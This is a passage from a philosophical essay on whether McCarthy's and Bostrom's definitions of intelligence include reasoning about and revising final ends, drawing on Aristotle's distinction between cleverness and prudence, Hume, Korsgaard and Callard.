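The higher ends that people mention, such as happiness or a good life, are also too vague to settle much. The nurse didn't compare painting and nursing by how much good life each produced, because she was still working out what to count as a good life. So the appeal to higher ends succeeds when the higher end is definite, as with the lawyer who wanted money. In other cases, it depends on first specifying the end.

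Some changes in people's ends don't seem to serve any earlier end. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, though they don't yet care about it or even like children. He suggests that they may have a final end of becoming someone who loves another person in this way, or of living as a parent does. That may be true of some of them. Others may find afterwards that they care about something new, in which case their ends have changed without much reasoning, which Hume could accept.

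### Intelligence and wisdom

A defender can also accept that people reason about their final ends, but say that this takes wisdom, not intelligence. Aristotle similarly distinguished cleverness, which finds the means to any aim, good or bad, from prudence, or practical wisdom. In a translation of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, prudent people deliberate well when they are correct about what serves the end "of which prudence has a true conception". A clever swindler may plan well, but he lacks that conception and so isn't prudent.

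People ordinarily distinguish cleverness from wisdom. We call some people brilliant fools, and we may ask a grandmother who left school at twelve for advice on whom to marry. McCarthy can define cleverness and leave wisdom to others, as Bostrom does in setting aside questions about what is prudent or morally right.

But the distinction doesn't separate two kinds of thinking. The nurse decided what she wanted using the same memory and imagination she would use to plan a trip. If a stroke destroyed her ability to foresee consequences or notice contradictions, she would get worse at both. Wisdom seems to include a good deal of intelligence, along with experience and good values. If so, the computational part of reasoning about ends belongs to intelligence, even if we call the whole thing wisdom.

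A definition restricted to cleverness is also narrower than many people want. Like the pebble collector, a merely clever agent can be flexible about everything except its final goal. Anyone who uses "human-level intelligence" to mean whatever people can do with their minds will want to include the ability to ask whether a project is worth continuing.

### What McCarthy's sentence covers

McCarthy's definition refers to "the ability to achieve goals in the world" without specifying where the goals come from or whether they can change. Bostrom says he means instrumental reasoning, and in Legg and Hutter's formula the environment supplies the rewards, so their versions do exclude reasoning about what to want.

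His other writings don't suggest that he wanted to exclude such reasoning. The 1969 definition requires an intelligent system to understand its own goals, and the 1983 note includes being good at deciding what to do. However, neither text describes a system that judges its final goals and replaces them.

The premise that the definition never counts revising ends as intelligence is therefore too strong. The definition does count making a vague goal definite, noticing that two goals conflict when a further goal depends on resolving the conflict, and dropping a goal that gets in the way of others. It leaves out only cases in which someone replaces one final end with another for good reasons, and no further end explains why those reasons are good. Hume would say there are no such cases, but Korsgaard and Callard think there are.

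If they are right, we can't repair the definition just by letting goals change. If we rate the lawyer by the goals she had at thirty, she fails by giving up partnership, however good her reasons were. If we rate her by the goals she has at fifty, she may succeed, but so does the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. An agent could get a perfect score by wanting whatever was going to happen anyway. To tell the lawyer from the fox, we need a standard for when a change of ends is an improvement, and success in achieving goals can't provide it.
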